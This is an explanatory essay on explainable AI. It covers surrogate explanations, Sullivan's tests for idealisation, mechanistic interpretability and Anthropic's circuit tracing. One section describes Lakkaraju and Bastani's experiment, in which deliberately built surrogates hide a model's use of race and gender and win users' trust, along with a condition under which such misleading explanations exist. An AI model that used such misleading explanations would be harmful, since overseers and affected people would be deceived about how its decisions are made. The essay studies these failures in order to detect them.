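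Páez's main example is the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a model of diabetes risk. From the tree, a patient can learn that lowering his cholesterol and smoking less would together considerably affect how the model classifies him. Páez accepts that the tree doesn't give causal knowledge about the world, so the patient would need medical evidence to know whether the same changes would make him healthier.

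What-if questions can also expose the fault that worries Rudin. Suppose again that every past applicant had equal income and savings bands, so that the rule "approve if income is at least 2" matches the network on all of them. An applicant with both bands at 1 asks what would happen if he moved up one savings band. The rule predicts another refusal, but the network would approve him. Approximating the model's performance on past applicants is therefore not enough. The analyst also has to test the surrogate on the changes that people will ask about.

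### Sullivan's tests for a successful idealisation

Sullivan doesn't assume that surrogates succeed as idealisations. She sets out four stages at which one can fail.

| Stage | Question | For a letter to a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the explanation for? | Giving him the reason, or showing him how to get approved |
| Practice | What kind of distortion is it, and what justifies it? | Leaving out whatever made no difference to his case |
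| Ideals and rules | Which test would show that the distortion is harmless? | One of the three rules below |
| Presentation | Does the user know what the explanation simplifies? | The letter says that the tree is an approximation |

She proposes three possible rules for the third stage, based on the idea that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference. Here b is the underlying model and e is the surrogate.

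- *Map* requires b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination* requires b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any set that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Removing those features must leave the model's decision unchanged.
- *Prob* relaxes either rule, requiring it to hold with a probability above some threshold t.

The two-test tree fails *map* but passes the relaxed version at t = 0.8, since it matches the network on 87.5% of applicants. The local savings rule passes *map* within income band 1. The rule treats income as irrelevant, so to test *elimination* the analyst has to remove income and run the network again. But the network still needs a value for income, and the rule doesn't specify one. If she sets it to 0, the applicant with savings band 2 changes from approved to refused. If she sets it to 3, the two refused applicants in income band 1 become approved.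 The rule fails *elimination* with either value.

By these standards, Sullivan finds that the leading methods often fail. She cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the underlying model only about 85% of the time and LIME often scored lower. She suspects that even a threshold of 0.8 is too low to establish what caused a decision. She knew of no experiment that tested *elimination* directly, but other researchers had hidden a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. This suggests that neither method would pass reliably. A probabilistic rule might be enough for a developer looking for bugs, but a refused applicant may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

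Sullivan disagrees with Rudin about whether falsehood disqualifies an explanation, but she is almost as critical of current methods. Her final stage adds the requirement that people know what an explanation leaves out. This is usually true in physics, where physicists know that real particles interact. But an applicant who reads "approve if the income band is at least 2" has no reason to suspect that the network also uses savings.

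### Forty-one law students and a biased model

An early experiment showed that a surrogate that looks faithful can badly mislead people. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to exclude race and gender, and to include previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

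The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. It was correct for 83% of defendants in a held-out test set. Because the model was a set of readable rules, the researchers could show it to some students and find out whether they would trust it if they knew how it worked. The researchers also built three surrogates with nearly equal fidelity. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

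| What the student saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | used | not used | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | 97.3% | not used | not used | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | 98.9% | used | used | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | 98.2% | not used | used | 88% |

The students' written reasons confirmed that they had mainly looked for race and gender. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect.

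Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, and 9.1% is probably one person. The gap between one student in ten and seven or more in ten is still unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers designed two of the surrogates to mislead, so the experiment shows what a dishonest company could do but doesn't measure how often ordinary surrogates mislead people.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that perfect fidelity is no protection. In their proof, a permitted feature and a prohibited one always have the same value. The model uses the prohibited feature and the surrogate uses the permitted one, so they never disagree on real cases. The two features don't have to match exactly. If users would reject a model that relies on prohibited features, a misleading surrogate exists whenever

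L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊.

Here L is the error of the best unrestricted surrogate, and ε_R is how far the best model without the prohibited features departs from the original. The term ε_A is the fidelity lost when a surrogate of that restricted model must also avoid those features, and ε₊ is the largest error users will accept. If, for example, L and ε_R were both 0.01 and ε_A were 0.005, the left side would be 0.035, so users who accept an error of 5% could be misled.

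This reverses Rudin's example, because the model uses race and the surrogate hides it. Sullivan's *elimination* rule could expose the deception. Surrogate 3 treats race as irrelevant, and an inspector could test this by changing a defendant's recorded race and checking whether the model's prediction changed. The inspector would need to query the model, which the students could not do. In a small follow-up, Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore different explanations of the model, including ones organised by race and gender, and only one trusted the model.

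Later writers have also considered explanations that mislead people without deliberate fraud. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to trust explanations too much, which makes them vulnerable even to output that follows the field's best practice. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, separates intentional from unintentional deception and attributes deceptive explanations partly to technical limits, cognitive biases and organisations' priorities. The lender's two-test tree could mislead people unintentionally if a letter left out the two applicants the tree gets wrong.

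### Explanations already inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. An analyst adds a surrogate tree to a trained network, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think researchers should look for an explanation already in the network. On their view, a network that has learned to handle new cases contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour. This "ur-explanation", as they call it, consists of the computations the network performs on the concepts it has learned. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also says that good explanations should uncover these internal structures.

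Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard than fidelity. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's internal values at each layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that a post hoc method may produce a "just-so story" that fits the outputs on some inputs and nothing else.

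The six-test tree is only behaviourally faithful to the lender's network. The rule "add the bands and approve at 3 or more" does better without matching completely. Take the three applicants whose bands add up to 2:

| Income | Savings | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The total of the bands determines the sum in the last column but not what either neuron computes, so the clearest account of the lender's policy is only partly faithful to the network's steps.

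Writing out all the model's arithmetic for one applicant is an easy way to get a complete account, and Erasmus and colleagues would count it as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such a trace always exists but say that it is usually neither concise nor illuminating. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, describes two kinds of failure: rationales that are faithful to the model but that no one can use, and readable stories that are only weakly connected to what the model did.

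Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a standard argument for scientific realism to argue that ur-explanations exist. Scientific theories predict new observations so well that their success would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Networks also predict new cases well, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something real in the data. The same reasoning applies to the researchers' account of a network. If that account correctly predicts the activity at each layer and the effects of interventions, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

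The argument gives some reason to believe that there is structure to find, but much less reason to believe Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that each network has only one ur-explanation. A network with two interchangeable neurons can support several equally good accounts until someone intervenes on the neurons, which is the identifiability problem again. They also accept that a network may rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty heuristics, in which case there may be little of interest to uncover.

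Their larger concession is that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. Someone who needs a safety guarantee needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. A network might even use "alien" concepts that no human could understand. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is their name for the hope that few important concepts are like this, but they offer no argument for it.

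The network already contains a computation, but a researcher still has to produce an account of it at some level of detail and for some reader. This is consistent with Ciatto and colleagues' view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with them about what makes an account good. Ciatto and colleagues compare outputs, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare the intermediate steps.

### Replacing part of a language model

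Anthropic's work on language models shows how hard it is to distinguish uncovering an explanation from building a surrogate. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Each of its layers usually contains an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons, which processes it at each position. Because most neurons serve many functions, labelling them one by one explains little about the model.

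Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train another component to imitate the neuron blocks. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, few of them active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's neuron block and all later ones. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + a penalty for active features,

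where y_ℓ is the output of the neuron block at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it. The two terms pull against each other, much as fidelity and the number of rules do in a surrogate tree. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the neuron blocks with the features, keep the original attention components, and call the result a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This test is hard because the researchers used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and because a language model chooses among thousands of tokens rather than between "approve" and "refuse". Still,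 by Rudin's standard, the replacement model is wrong on about half of these prompts.

To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at their values on that prompt. They also add back the difference between each reconstruction and the original. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also describes this step. The corrected model exactly reproduces the original model's internal outputs and final answer on that prompt.

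This agreement is not evidence that the features are right, because the same correction would make any surrogate agree. Suppose an analyst imitates the sum of the lender's two neurons with a formula that ignores savings, "four times the income band, plus 5". For the applicant with income 2 and savings 0, the formula gives 13 and the network gives 10. Adding an error term of −3 makes them match, which hides the difference in how they work until the input changes. If the applicant's savings band then rises to 1, the network's sum becomes 12, which is above 11, so it approves him. The corrected formula still gives 10 and refuses him.

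Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms, and they test for differences by intervening.

### From an attribution graph to a labelled diagram

Once the local replacement model is ready, a program calculates how strongly each active feature affects the others. The effect of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

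where a_s is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Because the researchers have fixed the other nonlinear steps, the total input to a feature is simply the sum of the effects on it. The result is an attribution graph, which also includes the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A pruning program typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%, and hundreds of nodes may still remain.

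In one example, the 18-layer model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features and labelled the groups. Their diagram has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter, then leads to a group labelled "say DAG". Other groups have labels such as "in an acronym". The word "National" has little effect in the graph. They suspect that it mainly influences where the model directs its attention, which their method doesn't explain.

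They test such graphs by changing the activity of a feature's direction inside the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agree qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. This test provides better evidence than matching outputs because it can expose a surrogate that produces the same outputs through the wrong mechanism.

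Interventions are needed because the training method can favour the wrong mechanism. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* examines a small logical model whose mechanism was already known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but hid its intermediate steps, replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. The penalty for active features can encourage this, since a shortcut may need fewer of them. The post also gives preliminary evidence that in real language models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

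The same thing happens on a small scale if an analyst describes the lender's network as "twice the income band, plus twice the savings band, plus 6". The formula is exact, but it leaves out the neurons, so it doesn't show that savings count against the applicant in neuron A.

Other groups have taken up the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe software that applies it to open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They also mention ten earlier investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on topics such as planning and multi-step reasoning. The software's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, divides the work into computing a graph, viewing and annotating it, and intervening on features. In Ciatto and colleagues' terms, these steps and the earlier ones serve different purposes.

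| Step | Result | In the agent-based account |
|---|---|---|
| Train the transcoder and substitute it for the neuron blocks | A replacement model for any prompt | Explaining, with a global surrogate |
| Add error terms and fix attention for one prompt | A corrected model for that prompt | Explaining, with a local surrogate |
| Compute and draw the graph | A display of the local surrogate | Representation |
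| Prune the graph | A simpler and less complete display | Representation, with some loss of accuracy |
| Group and label the features | "say DAG", "in an acronym" | Interpreting |
| Intervene on the original model | Evidence for or against the graph | A check on the surrogate |

Circuit tracing examines the inside of the network, but it still uses a surrogate. Its replacement model is a second model trained to imitate parts of the original, so Rudin's question of whether a surrogate reaches the same output for different reasons applies to it too. Researchers can compare the replacement model with the original at every layer, whereas they can compare a surrogate tree only at the output.

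A separate problem is that a person or another language model can mislabel the features of a faithful surrogate. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "say DAG" because of this one prompt, but the feature in fact promotes any acronym that ends in G. The mistake would not make the replacement model less faithful, since the label plays no part in the computation. An intervention on this prompt could still have the predicted effect, because suppressing the feature would make "DAG" less likely under either description. To find the mistake, she would have to look at other prompts on which the feature is active, such as one that ends in a different acronym.
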